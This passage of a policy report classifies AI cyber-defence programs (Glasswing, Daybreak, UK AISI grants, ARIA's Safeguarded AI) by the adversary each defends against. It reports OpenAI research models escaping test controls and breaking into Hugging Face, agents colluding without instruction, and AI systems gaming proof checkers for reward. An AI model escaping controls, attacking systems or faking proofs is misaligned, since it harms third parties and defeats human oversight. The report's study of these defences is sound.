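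DARPA's average cost of about $152 per task is low compared with the fees companies pay people for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. It doesn't include the work of getting maintainers to accept a patch and users to install it, which became a central concern of the company programs that followed.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, after concluding that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic committed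 up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. The difficulty had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them. DARPA's scoring had already given patches three times the weight of proofs that a flaw existed.

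In its April announcement, Anthropic named state-sponsored attackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It also feared that models with these abilities would soon spread to developers or users less committed to safety. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's June announcement that it was adding about 150 organisations, raised the concern that other companies might release equally capable models without safeguards against misuse. Both descriptions of the threat involve people using AI as a tool, and neither includes a model that attacks without instructions, although Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found, without human steering, nearly all of the flaws the company described in detail.

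On 6 October 2026 Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move to the "Specialized Access" tier of a larger program for vetted security professionals.

### OpenAI's grants and Daybreak

OpenAI began funding cyber defence earlier, through a grant program that opened in 2023. A year later, the program had received more than 600 applications, according to OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024), which describes some of the projects but gives no funding amounts.

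Several of those projects protect AI systems from people. A laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on defences against prompt injection, and one at Dartmouth College tried to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data. Other grants supported conventional cyber-defence. Researchers at Boston University worked on language models that detect and fix flaws in code, and a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, explored AI agents that respond to network intruders. An intruder could in principle be an AI, but OpenAI does not mention an AI intruder that acts on its own.

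OpenAI's much larger Daybreak program followed in May 2026. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* presents it as a more open alternative to Anthropic's tightly restricted model. Daybreak gives approved defenders access to OpenAI models with fewer restrictions on security work, along with tools that scan code and propose patches.

In June OpenAI added Patch the Planet, which it founded with Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's competition. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), open-source maintainers were receiving thousands of AI-generated reports, many of them wrong, so Patch the Planet pays security researchers to check flaws and patches before maintainers see them. OpenAI's later program page, *Daybreak*, reports 65 projects under review, 1,885 possible flaws, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers accepted. Acceptance by a maintainer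 who knows the project is a stricter test than the automatic checks in DARPA's competition, but it still doesn't involve an attacker.

OpenAI's June announcement refers throughout to "attackers" and "malicious actors". Like Anthropic's announcements from the same period, it doesn't identify a misaligned AI as the threat.

### Did the wording change after July 2026?

OpenAI's own research models broke into Hugging Face after escaping the controls on a test. The break-in gave both companies a reason to reconsider whom their programs defend against. If AI companies were ever going to name an AI acting on its own as the adversary in their defence programs, the following weeks were the likely time to do it.

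In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026), OpenAI comes close to describing a threat from misaligned AI. It warns that "threat actors" will increasingly use AI for cyberattacks, "including in fully autonomous ways". The AI carries out such an attack by itself, but a person or group still decides to launch it, so it counts as human misuse. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, published the same day, refers simply to "attackers".

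In its post about expanding Daybreak, OpenAI mentions misalignment as a risk of the models it gives to defenders. It says that models with fewer safeguards carry additional risks from "misuse or misalignment", and recommends running them in isolated environments, having their riskier actions reviewed automatically and limiting them to authorised systems. It also promises more alignment training for future Daybreak models. These measures restrain OpenAI's models, whereas the defences that Daybreak users build with those models are meant to protect against human attackers.

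Brockman draws a similar conclusion in a longer account of the incident. He describes an "agentic collective" that autonomously broke into two companies' systems, and acknowledges that OpenAI had underestimated its models' abilities. Yet he treats the incident as a preview of what "a typical threat actor" will soon be able to do. This is a reasonable inference about abilities, since a criminal could order an AI to do what these models did unprompted. It is less useful for predicting where an attack will start, because OpenAI's models began inside the company's own research systems, while most criminals would have to break in from outside.

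In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter calling for stronger cyber defence. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) connects the letter to recent incidents in which AI models escaped tests and breached several organisations. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, opens by warning of "AI-enabled cyber attacks" as models around the world improve. The phrase could include an AI acting alone, but it more naturally describes attackers who use AI.

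OpenAI used the same expression in September in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), when it committed $1 billion to help water systems, power grids, local governments and other organisations with small security budgets. Its guide to continuous defence, *The defender’s window is closing*, goes further and describes AI agents as carrying out the attacks. Elsewhere, however, the guide describes the opponents as "attackers abusing" open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

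The clearest reference to an AI acting on its own is in the accompanying slides, OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*. One slide recounts how OpenAI's research models escaped their controls and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, as an example of how agents can combine several weaknesses. The playbook's case for urgent action starts with attackers' access to open-weight models, and none of its recommended steps is specific to an AI that escapes from its developer. Under the counting rule, misaligned AI is therefore recorded as mentioned, but not as the program's main threat.

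Anthropic's wording changed even less. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, published on 21 August 2026, the company still worries about a "malicious actor" and about offensive abilities in "the wrong hands". Anthropic says it and its partners verify that the model stays within its intended scope, but it lists this among its measures to prevent abuse. The post doesn't mention the Hugging Face break-in.

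At least three things could explain this consistency. Companies that sell AI models to defenders have little commercial incentive to present those models as the attackers. They may also expect human attackers to be the more immediate problem, since Brockman estimates that open-weight models with cyber abilities are only a few months behind the best ones. And who would have exploited a flaw may make little practical difference to someone patching a water utility's software. The announcements can't show which reason mattered most.

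### What the company programs assume and test

The company programs cover some of the routes of attack that DARPA's competition omitted. Daybreak users can examine system settings and suspicious activity as well as code. Brockman recommends looking for accounts with excessive permissions, and describes asking an OpenAI model to check his website. The model found 13 issues, including missing settings that would have made it harder for any attacker to forge emails in his name.

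Other parts of the programs are designed for human adversaries. OpenAI checks the identity of people who apply for Daybreak, requires individual users to have hardware security keys and asks for legal attestations. These checks control access to the AI model, so they aren't part of the protection for third parties. The repairs apply equally to human and AI attackers.

Both companies' programs include penetration tests, which simulate a break-in, and tests in which AI models try to exploit flaws. Staff choose the target and start the model, so these tests represent human misuse of AI tools. They are more demanding than DARPA's competition because they involve actual attempts to break in.

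| Program | Stated adversary | Assumed adversary | Tested adversary | Main label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Human attackers, some using AI | None | None | Actor-agnostic |
| Project Glasswing | States and other human attackers using AI | None for repairs | AI models directed by staff | Actor-agnostic |
| OpenAI's cyber grants | Human attackers | Human in several projects, none in others | Not specified | Human misuse (inferred) |
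| Daybreak | Human attackers using AI; misaligned AI mentioned | None for repairs | AI models directed by staff | Actor-agnostic |

Some of these programs fit the definition of defensive-technology funding better than others. DARPA's prizes clearly fit, because they paid for new tools that repair other people's software. Some of OpenAI's early grants don't, because they paid for ways to make AI systems themselves more secure. Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, fits better than most of the credits for Glasswing. The fund supports open-source security organisations that patch flaws, automate repairs in ways others can copy, or try new methods that block whole classes of attack.

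Daybreak's $1 billion is the hardest sum to classify. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes it as credit for OpenAI's products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. A water utility that accepts the credit may become much safer, but it is mostly receiving an existing service at a reduced price. Adding the full amount to DARPA's prizes would combine cash for new technology with the list price of OpenAI's products.

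## What do the UK AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants protect against?

The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In May 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, ministers gave it up to £8.5 million to pay outside researchers to study how society could withstand AI-related harm. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* gave deepfakes and cyberattacks as examples of the risks. Most of the money awarded so far has gone to other problems. At least half of the 20 projects concern AI that fails or people who use it badly, and none clearly builds a defence against an AI that attacks on its own.

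### Safety beyond the model

The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) explains the program's purpose. The Institute had so far concentrated on AI models, but the danger also depends on the systems and infrastructure in which they operate. The AI Safety Institute's guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, defines systemic safety as trying to protect societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of AI deployment. Model safety, by contrast, means making the models themselves safer.

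The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses misinformation to illustrate which projects are eligible. Retraining a model to make fewer false statements would be out of scope because it is work on the model itself, but helping readers recognise legitimate content, even if AI output remains unreliable, would be eligible.

Systemic safety, like defensive technology, leaves the AI unmodified, but it covers much more. The Institute invited proposals to study society's weak points, gather new data about them, or fix them. For example, a survey of how town-hall staff use chatbots could win a grant without producing any technology.

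The call was a poor match for work on misaligned AI for two reasons. Its ban on model-focused projects excluded most attempts to restrain an AI. The Institute also asked for research on the next two to five years and was less interested in very advanced abilities that might take much longer to develop. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had ordered them to do, less than two years after the call opened, well within that period.

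### How the Institute chose the projects

The first phase opened on 15 October 2024 with £4 million, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the AI Security Institute's 2025 announcement of the winners, reports that more than 300 applicants responded. They had six weeks to apply. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, which an expert panel chaired by Siân John of NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, then assessed. The Institute gave 20 of them seed grants of up to £200,000 each for about a year of exploratory work.

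The guide for applicants allowed officials to use some random selection when shortlisting proposals. A topic may therefore be missing from the awards because nobody proposed it, because reviewers disliked the proposal, or possibly by chance.

### The 20 awards

Judging by their titles, ten projects concern accidents or institutional failure, five concern misuse, privacy or confidentiality, and five concern the behaviour of AI agents and how AI systems make decisions. The table lists the projects in that order but applies the labels from the first section strictly. Only C3Infer's label is based on published results. The other labels are provisional because they are based on project titles and the Institute's one-line descriptions of its themes.

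| Project | Organisations | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFEHAZ: AI in high-hazard environments | Health and Safety Executive, Emlyn Square | Accident | AI could fail at a dangerous site |
| CLIO: oversight of language models in clinics | Newton's Tree | Accident | Clinicians must supervise fallible tools |
| Agentic AI in judicial decisions | Ulster | Accident | Courts could rely on poor advice |
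| AEGIS: AI guide for investment strategies | Edinburgh | Accident (weak evidence) | The title names no harm; the Institute's theme for finance is AI-related failure |
| Synthetic data in autonomous vehicles | Coventry | Accident | Flawed training data could make vehicles unsafe |
| Learning from AI safety incidents | Nottingham | Accident | Investigators look for causes to prevent a repeat |
| Human-AI competencies | King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics | Accident | Automation could erode operators' skills |
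| Work for AI Safety | Queen Mary University of London | Accident | Workers need the skills to counter AI risks |
| Guiding the boots on the ground | Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin | Accident | Public bodies could adopt AI badly |
| BRA(AI)N: resilience and accountability | East Anglia, Sussex | Accident (weak evidence) | "Accountability" suggests poor oversight, not an attacker |
| AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents | Alan Turing Institute | Human misuse | People could use fake content to inflame unrest |
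| PRIV-LOC: AI that locates people from images | Southampton, University College London, Queensland University of Technology | Human misuse (inferred) | Somebody has to want to find the person |
| AI agents for information veracity | Oxford, McGill, Mila | Actor-agnostic (inferred) | A reliability check can work whoever or whatever wrote the text |
| C3Infer: confidential AI inference | Imperial College London | Actor-agnostic | It limits where data can go, whatever causes a leak |
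| WearAI: AI in smart wearables | Glasgow, Edinburgh | Unclear | Spying and ordinary use could both harm privacy |
| Safety of operating-system AI agents | Oxford | Unclear | An agent could err, obey an attacker or pursue its own ends |
| AI and Hard Choices | Oxford | Unclear | Bad choices could be errors or misalignment |
| AI agents in competitive and cooperative games | Edinburgh | Accident | Agents could collude without any designer intending it |
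| Cooperation among AI agents in telecoms | Leeds | Accident | Agents on a shared network could interact badly |
| Cooperative behaviour of generative agents | King's College London | Accident | The subject is how agents interact, not an attack |

In *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, Carl Macrae, who leads the Nottingham project, urges people who govern AI safety to learn from air crash investigators. His examples include biased diagnostic tools and hidden weaknesses in the vision of self-driving vehicles, both of which can cause harm without an attacker. The essay predates the grant, but it supports the accident label.

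### What C3Infer's results change

C3Infer's published work is broader than its title, which suggests protection against people who steal data. The team's website, *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference*, describes keeping data confidential by restricting how the parts of a system communicate.

Suppose a hospital wants a company's AI model to read patient records. The hospital keeps the records in one confidential virtual machine, a part of a computer that the hardware shields from whoever runs the rest, and the company runs its model in another. *CAEC* (2025), one of the project's papers, presents a way to protect communication between two such machines. The team's later system, Mica, lets each side set rules for which connections are allowed, and trusted firmware checks those rules before opening a connection. If the rules give the model no connection to the outside,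 it can't send the records out that way. This holds whether a thief has tampered with the model or the model has goals of its own, so the defence passes the swap test. The protection still depends on the hardware and firmware, and *CAEC* leaves a mathematical proof of its shared-memory design to future work.

The two leaders of C3Infer have since helped to apply this technology to AI agents. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as potentially malicious, whether because an attacker has tricked it or because of the model's own behaviour. The agent runs in one protected machine while a supervisor in another checks and logs its network and file requests, and taking over the first machine doesn't give the agent control of the second. Airlock is therefore designed to guard against misaligned AI as well as human attackers, but it does so by restraining the agent,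 so it isn't a defensive technology in the sense used here. The Institute's grant also may not have paid for it.

### When AI agents do what nobody asked

The Institute says its work on agents in games explores how collusion might emerge "without designer intent". For example, three phone companies might each let an AI agent bid for capacity on a shared network, with instructions to keep costs down. The agents could find that bidding against one another raises the price for all of them and start taking turns, even though nobody told them to collude. The owner of the network would then lose money.

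This only partly fits the definition of misaligned AI. No human directed the harm, but each agent is still pursuing its user's goal of saving money, even if the result harms everybody else. Under the definitions in the first section, a bad interaction of this kind counts as an accident. The case would look different if the agents began to disguise their bids from an auditor, because they would then be adapting to the people trying to stop them.

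Research on how agents cooperate could still help defenders, because understanding how groups like the one that broke into Hugging Face form may make them easier to break up. Defenders also need a way to stop such groups, and the Institute's examples for applicants included circuit-breaking algorithms. These would presumably halt activity that crosses a set limit, much as stock exchanges suspend trading in a crash. A circuit breaker in a telecoms network could stop agents whether they were colluding, faulty or hostile. The Leeds researchers may have something like this in mind under "safety and governance", but none of the project titles mentions a circuit breaker.

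The Oxford project on operating-system agents deals with AI that controls a computer for its user. Such an agent might delete files by mistake, follow instructions hidden in a web page or pursue its own goals, and the project's title covers all three. The project plans to evaluate and certify agents, which suggests that the researchers will examine the AI rather than protect the people it might harm.

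The other Oxford project, *AI and Hard Choices*, comes closest to alignment research. The Institute hopes it will help AI systems make "safer and more aligned choices". The project's "parity model" is named after the philosophical idea that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either, as may be true of careers in law and music. An AI that assumes one option must be best could choose with unjustified confidence when it should ask someone. Correcting that would mean changing how the AI decides, which seems to conflict with the call's ban on model-focused work.

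### Strict and loose counts

Under a strict reading, a project counts as aimed at misaligned AI only if it builds a defence against an AI that acts harmfully without human direction. A loose reading includes any project about unrequested AI behaviour.

| Label | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accident or institutional failure | 13 | 10 |
| Human misuse | 2 | 2 |
| Actor-agnostic | 2 | 2 |
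| Misaligned AI | 0 | 5 |
| Unclear | 3 | 1 |

An intermediate count could include the three projects on interactions between agents, or only the one on games, which the Institute explicitly links to unintended collusion. The strict count better reflects what the defences are built to stop, because none of the five projects in the loose count is known to protect anybody from a hostile AI. Even under the loose count, the grants total at most £1 million.

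The program as a whole is classified as protecting mainly against accident or institutional failure, with misaligned AI recorded as a mention. The stated adversary is a human who makes deepfakes or launches cyberattacks, though the government also wanted research on AI systems that fail unexpectedly. The tested adversary is recorded as "none specified" because the guide for applicants invites researchers to test their interventions but doesn't specify an adversary.

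### What the call had asked for

The awards differ noticeably from the call. ResearchConnect, a service that tracks research funding, lists three examples of suitable work in its notice *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*. One was improving trust in authentic media and protecting people from AI-generated misinformation, which two awards match well. Another was measuring, modelling or reducing the harmful "secondary effects" of AI systems that act autonomously on digital platforms, which fits several of the projects on agents. That phrase suggests side effects of ordinary use rather than an attack by the AI.

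The remaining example was protecting infrastructure such as energy or healthcare from an AI-enabled cyberattack. No award has this as its evident purpose, although ministers led both funding announcements with cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute also said when it opened the program that systemic safety would assess how vulnerable critical infrastructure was to such attacks and look for ways to make it less vulnerable. C3Infer could limit the damage from a break-in, but it protects data used by AI models rather than the infrastructure itself.

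The longer list of examples gave applicants more room to propose defences against misaligned AI. The Institute asked what new threats AI agents might pose that developers couldn't deal with before release, and how self-modification or a model's awareness of its own situation would affect how agents interact. It also suggested tools to screen DNA orders, identify new pathogens early and respond automatically to cyber threats. Much of this would work against both human and AI attackers. None of these defences appears among the award titles, so the grants funded work on a narrower set of problems than the call described.

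### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications. It lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all cases of human misuse. The Institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

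Kyle (2025) gave further reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons technology committee. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department was dealing with bias through other programs.

Misaligned AI remained part of the Institute's remit. In the speech that announced the new name, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the Institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". However, he announced a new team for criminal misuse but none for loss of control.

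Kyle insisted that the Institute's work would not change, but some outside experts saw a move away from safety and towards national security. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports criticism from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that the change removed civil society's concerns from the Institute's scope and gave affected people fewer ways to challenge its work. These criticisms concern bias and public accountability, not a loss of interest in misaligned AI.

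The new name can't have influenced applications for the systemic grants, because the deadline had passed in November 2024. Many of the winning projects, such as those on workers' skills and on AI in local government, would look out of place in an institute devoted only to national security. The Institute's next scheme, the Challenge Fund, came three weeks after the name change and is closer to the new emphasis. On its grants page, the AI Security Institute warns of "bad actors" who try to get around AI safeguards and invites research on cyberattacks and misuse, though the fund is also open to other work on safe AI. The Institute has backed research on misaligned AI separately, through its Alignment Project.

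### Results and the missing second phase

The first phase was supposed to lead to a larger one. One of the main measures of success in the guide for applicants was finding promising directions for bigger grants, and £4.5 million of the original £8.5 million remained for later rounds.

At the end of May 2026, the Institute's grants page still described the 20 projects as being in their "delivery period" and listed no findings or second phase. Parts of the page were out of date, though. It still had an invitation to a March 2025 webinar, so a second phase could have begun without appearing there. The clearest results so far are C3Infer's papers and its freely available code.

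## Why did ARIA's Safeguarded AI move from rogue AI to cyberattack?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research, is running the £59 million Safeguarded AI program until the end of 2027. In 2024, the program's aim was to protect society from AI systems acting on their own. By 2026, ARIA was spending the program's applications funding on software mathematically proven to be secure, and it described the danger as a growing number of capable hackers.

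Safeguarded AI at first had a misaligned AI as its main adversary, which was never true of DARPA's competition or the AI Security Institute's grants. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis he wrote as the program's first director, Dalrymple (2024) hoped to reduce "humanity's vulnerability to potential future 'rogue AIs'" to an acceptable level.

### How the gatekeeper was meant to work

Developers mostly judge a model's safety by asking it a list of questions or by having skilled people try to make it misbehave. Dalrymple objected that neither method shows what the model will do in a situation nobody tried. He wanted a guarantee that covers every starting condition within a defined range. The tool for this is formal verification, which uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification.

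Suppose an AI is to balance an electricity grid, one of Dalrymple's examples. Engineers, with help from other AI systems, would write a world model, a mathematical description of how demand, power stations and cables behave. They would then use the model to write a safety specification, which might require that the AI's choices have less than a one-in-a-million chance of cutting off a hospital that would have kept its power if the AI had done nothing. An AI system would search for a proof that the controller meets this specification, and a separate program would check the proof. If verification failed while the grid was running, a more cautious backup controller would take over.

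The checker can be much simpler than the AI that finds the proof. Finding the factors of a huge number may take years, but anyone can multiply them to see whether they are right. Similarly, people can understand and verify a small checking program even if they don't know how the AI found the proof. Dalrymple used the term "gatekeeper" for the AI that would keep an agent within its proven limits.

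The threat in this plan came from the controller itself. Dalrymple asked for specifications that concentrate on harm "from within the system", which would cover both a misaligned AI and a faulty one. A gatekeeper restrains an AI, so it isn't a defensive technology in the sense used here. But the plan also included resilience from the start, because Dalrymple had in mind a later stage in which people would use safely restrained AI to build defences against rogue AIs released by others.

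Dalrymple treated human misuse mainly as a side effect of the machine-learning work. He warned that the work would reduce the risk of accidents but make AI easier to misuse, so he wanted it done in a secure facility with most results kept private.

The early grants, in an older list on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, went to 22 projects on the underlying theory, with titles such as "Event Structures as World Models". A few titles refer to safe AI, but none refers to a rogue AI or an attacker.

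### Why would rivals accept a gatekeeper?

A gatekeeper offers no protection against the AI of a company that refuses to install one. Dalrymple therefore needed a reason for competing developers or countries to accept the limits, and he looked for one in a simple game-theoretic model.

Two players each choose between mainstream AI development and a safer path, where they use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. An accident leaves both with nothing. A player who takes the safe path alone almost certainly loses the race. If both take it, they earn less for some years until the dangerous period ends, and then earn as much as they would have from mainstream development.

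The result depends on how long the restricted period lasts and how much of unrestricted AI's profit the players can earn during it. Dalrymple discounts future income at 5.33% a year, an American interest rate at the time of writing. At that rate, income after year ten makes up about 59% of the total value. If safe systems earn 16.9% of the full profit during the first ten years, that adds about 7 percentage points, so two players who cooperate keep about 66% of the full value.

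Now suppose mainstream development has a 50% chance of ending in an accident, which Dalrymple defends as the least confident assumption one can make. A player who breaks the agreement will almost certainly win the race but can expect only 50% of the full value, because half the time an accident leaves nothing to win. A player who keeps the agreement can expect 66%, minus any remaining accident risk on the safe path. Keeping it is better as long as the other player does the same.

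Dalrymple's thesis gives the years and the share of profit for three cases. The 66% is his own result, and the same calculation gives the other two percentages.

| Case | Restricted years | Share of profit in those years | Value kept if both cooperate | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Both prefer to race |
| What they would believe after a successful program | 13 | 6% | 54% | Cooperation is rational if the other side cooperates |
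| How things would really stand after a successful program | 10 | 16.9% | 66% | Cooperation is rational if the other side cooperates |

The program was meant to use a working demonstration to persuade scientists that safe AI could arrive sooner and earn more than they had thought. Governments and companies would then have grounds for a deal.

The model shows that such a deal could hold, but not that anyone would make it. Even in the favourable cases, racing is still the best reply to a rival who races. The result also depends heavily on Dalrymple's assumption that the loser of a safe race would get at least 99% as much as the winner, because he expects safe systems to serve many countries. If the loser got only half as much, the average value of cooperating would fall from 66% to just under 50%, and players would again gain by cheating. The model also has only two players, with no way to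 bind a third party who downloads a powerful AI model and ignores the agreement.

### Two years, two changes of plan

Dalrymple had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper. ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, according to the *Safeguarded AI* funding page. ARIA then cancelled the award shortly before applications closed.

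In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple says the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations. He now thought AI companies would soon produce most of the abilities he had planned to fund, and he would probably not have picked a winner. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools for writing and checking proofs.

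A few months later ARIA also dropped its planned second round of funding for safeguarded AI in physical systems such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity. The reason, according to its program page, *Safeguarded AI*, was that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use AI has both peaceful and harmful uses.) This matters for the two-player model because a gatekeeper on a company's own service does not protect anyone from a person who runs a similar model at home without one.

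Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program since before its launch, took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the program changed direction because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

Faster progress made the machine-learning award seem unnecessary, so the money went to tools. As hope of an agreement faded, Ammann turned to societal resilience, because a country can strengthen its own systems without one. Neither reason implies that misaligned AI has become less dangerous, and faster progress would, if anything, bring the danger closer. The program is still interested in resilience, but the phrase "rogue AIs", the threat that originally justified that interest, does not appear in Ammann's thesis.

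Cybersecurity came first for practical reasons too. Dalrymple said in the interview that the program needed to make a difference sooner and that software gives faster feedback than physical systems. His favourite candidate at that point was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems used to communicate over dedicated wires and now use the internet. He still described this as "part of protecting the public from AI risks", but the risk he meant was that AI makes more people capable of sophisticated attacks.

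There was also a precedent in DARPA's HACMS program (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). About a decade earlier, it had put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and paid experts to attack the software. Ammann reports that the verified parts withstood sustained attack. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple gave his interview.

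### What the £20 million buys

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for proposals dated 20 May, offers £20 million for security-critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. Automated patching, by contrast, removes flaws one at a time. In the earlier example of the 16-character name, a patch adds the missing length check, while a proof would show that no input can write outside the space. If the proof is sound and covers the right property, there are no flaws of that kind for an attacker to find.

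Such proofs have been rare because they take so long. According to ARIA, researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system, which has only 9,300 lines of code. ARIA expects AI to reduce this work sharply. It cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, but only 44% and 27% in two others. These results make the idea plausible, but they don't show that it will work on most of the software ARIA wants to verify, which is far larger and messier than a benchmark task.

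The call funds three to six "blue" teams at about £2.5–3.5 million each, and one "red" team at £2–3 million to attack what they build. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and all the teams spend the last week studying the results and choosing a harder target. The red team can see the blue teams' work throughout, but the two sides must come from different organisations.

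ARIA has good reason to pay attackers to test software even after it has been proven to meet its specification, because the specification may be incomplete or the threat model may leave out a real route of attack. Applicants must state a threat model, and ARIA judges how realistic it is. Neither Foresight's call nor the AI Security Institute's asked as much of applicants.

ARIA's threat model is a world in which AI lowers the cost of attack and "the number and capability of threat actors" keeps growing. The examples around that phrase concern models that find flaws and people who get hold of such models, though "threat actors" could also include an AI. A post about the call, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, names the danger as "AI-enabled cyber offense" and compares the task to fixing the Y2K date bug.

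### What the call leaves out

ARIA limits its claim to what it calls pure cyber, meaning attacks "conducted by sending bits through wires". It leaves out four other routes:

- deceiving people, as in phishing
- systems that somebody has set up wrongly
- compromised suppliers
- physical side channels, such as working out a secret key from a chip's power use

ARIA acknowledges that these routes matter and that defenders need other measures against them. It argues that proofs would let defenders concentrate on what remains.

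ARIA estimates that pure cyber, which excludes phishing, other deception and compromised suppliers, accounts for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. It concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. The estimate is rough because it draws on two industry reports about breaches, and a given share of breaches need not cause the same share of the cost. ARIA also does not mention wrongly configured systems or side channels. If the 30–40% includes those, the part that proofs could prevent is smaller. Proofs, like patches, also do nothing about leaked credentials. Even on ARIA's figures, most of the cost comes from attacks that the program does not try to stop.

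### Eight awards

ARIA has funded eight cybersecurity projects, more than the call provided for. Its program page describes them as ranging "from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices", but gives no names or grant amounts. Eight grants at the lowest amount in the call would use the whole £20 million, leaving nothing for the red team, so either some grants are smaller or ARIA has found more money. More projects may follow, as Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, lists 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off for blue-team proposals.

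The call came out two months before the Hugging Face break-in, which may be why it doesn't mention AI agents that attack without orders. The British government has since begun to mention both dangers together. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised changes to a cybersecurity bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks as well as AI-powered attacks (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). ARIA could also mention both dangers in its next call without changing much of the work.

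### When the attacker may be the AI

The program still covers misaligned AI to some extent. In an appendix to the call, ARIA describes six examples of suitable targets, each with its own threat model.

| Example target | Attacker | What the proof would show |
|---|---|---|
| Control software for a private network (WireGuard) | An outsider, or a device that an outsider has taken over | Only authorised devices can find and reach one another |
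| Remote login (SSH) | An outsider who sends arbitrary data | Nobody gets in without valid authentication |
| Encrypted web connections (TLS 1.3) | An outsider who controls the network | Nobody can impersonate a server or weaken the encryption |
| Output checks for an AI system | Possibly the AI itself, after prompt injection or other hostile input | No output can bypass the checks |
| Proof checker | Any adversary, including an AI that writes proofs | The checker accepts only valid proofs |
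| Runtime for AI agents | An agent that hostile input has compromised | The agent can use only the tools and files it has permission for |

Two of the last three start mainly from prompt injection, which counts as human misuse, although all three resemble the old program. The confinement would work the same way against an agent with goals of its own. ARIA comes close to saying this when it explains that the runtime is meant only to limit what the agent can do, not to make it benign. Both targets restrain an AI, so under the definition used here they are grouped with the 2024 gatekeeper and not counted as defensive technologies.

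Of the six examples, only the proof checker both protects third parties and is aimed, at least partly, at an AI acting without human direction. ARIA warns that AI systems in training will be under strong pressure to find loopholes in the checker, since they earn rewards when it accepts their proofs. A system that learned to submit fake proofs would be pursuing an end its developers did not intend, even if no criminal was involved. A verified checker protects everyone who relies on the proofs without modifying that AI.

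ARIA says applicants need not follow these suggestions. The project on "containing AI agents" may resemble the sixth example. The stated adversary for the call as a whole is human, and misaligned AI is recorded as a mention. In testing, the adversary is a human red team, which ARIA expects to use AI. The call's main label is actor-agnostic, because a proof about every possible input holds whether a human or an AI sends it.

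### Can people use proofs from an AI they don't trust?

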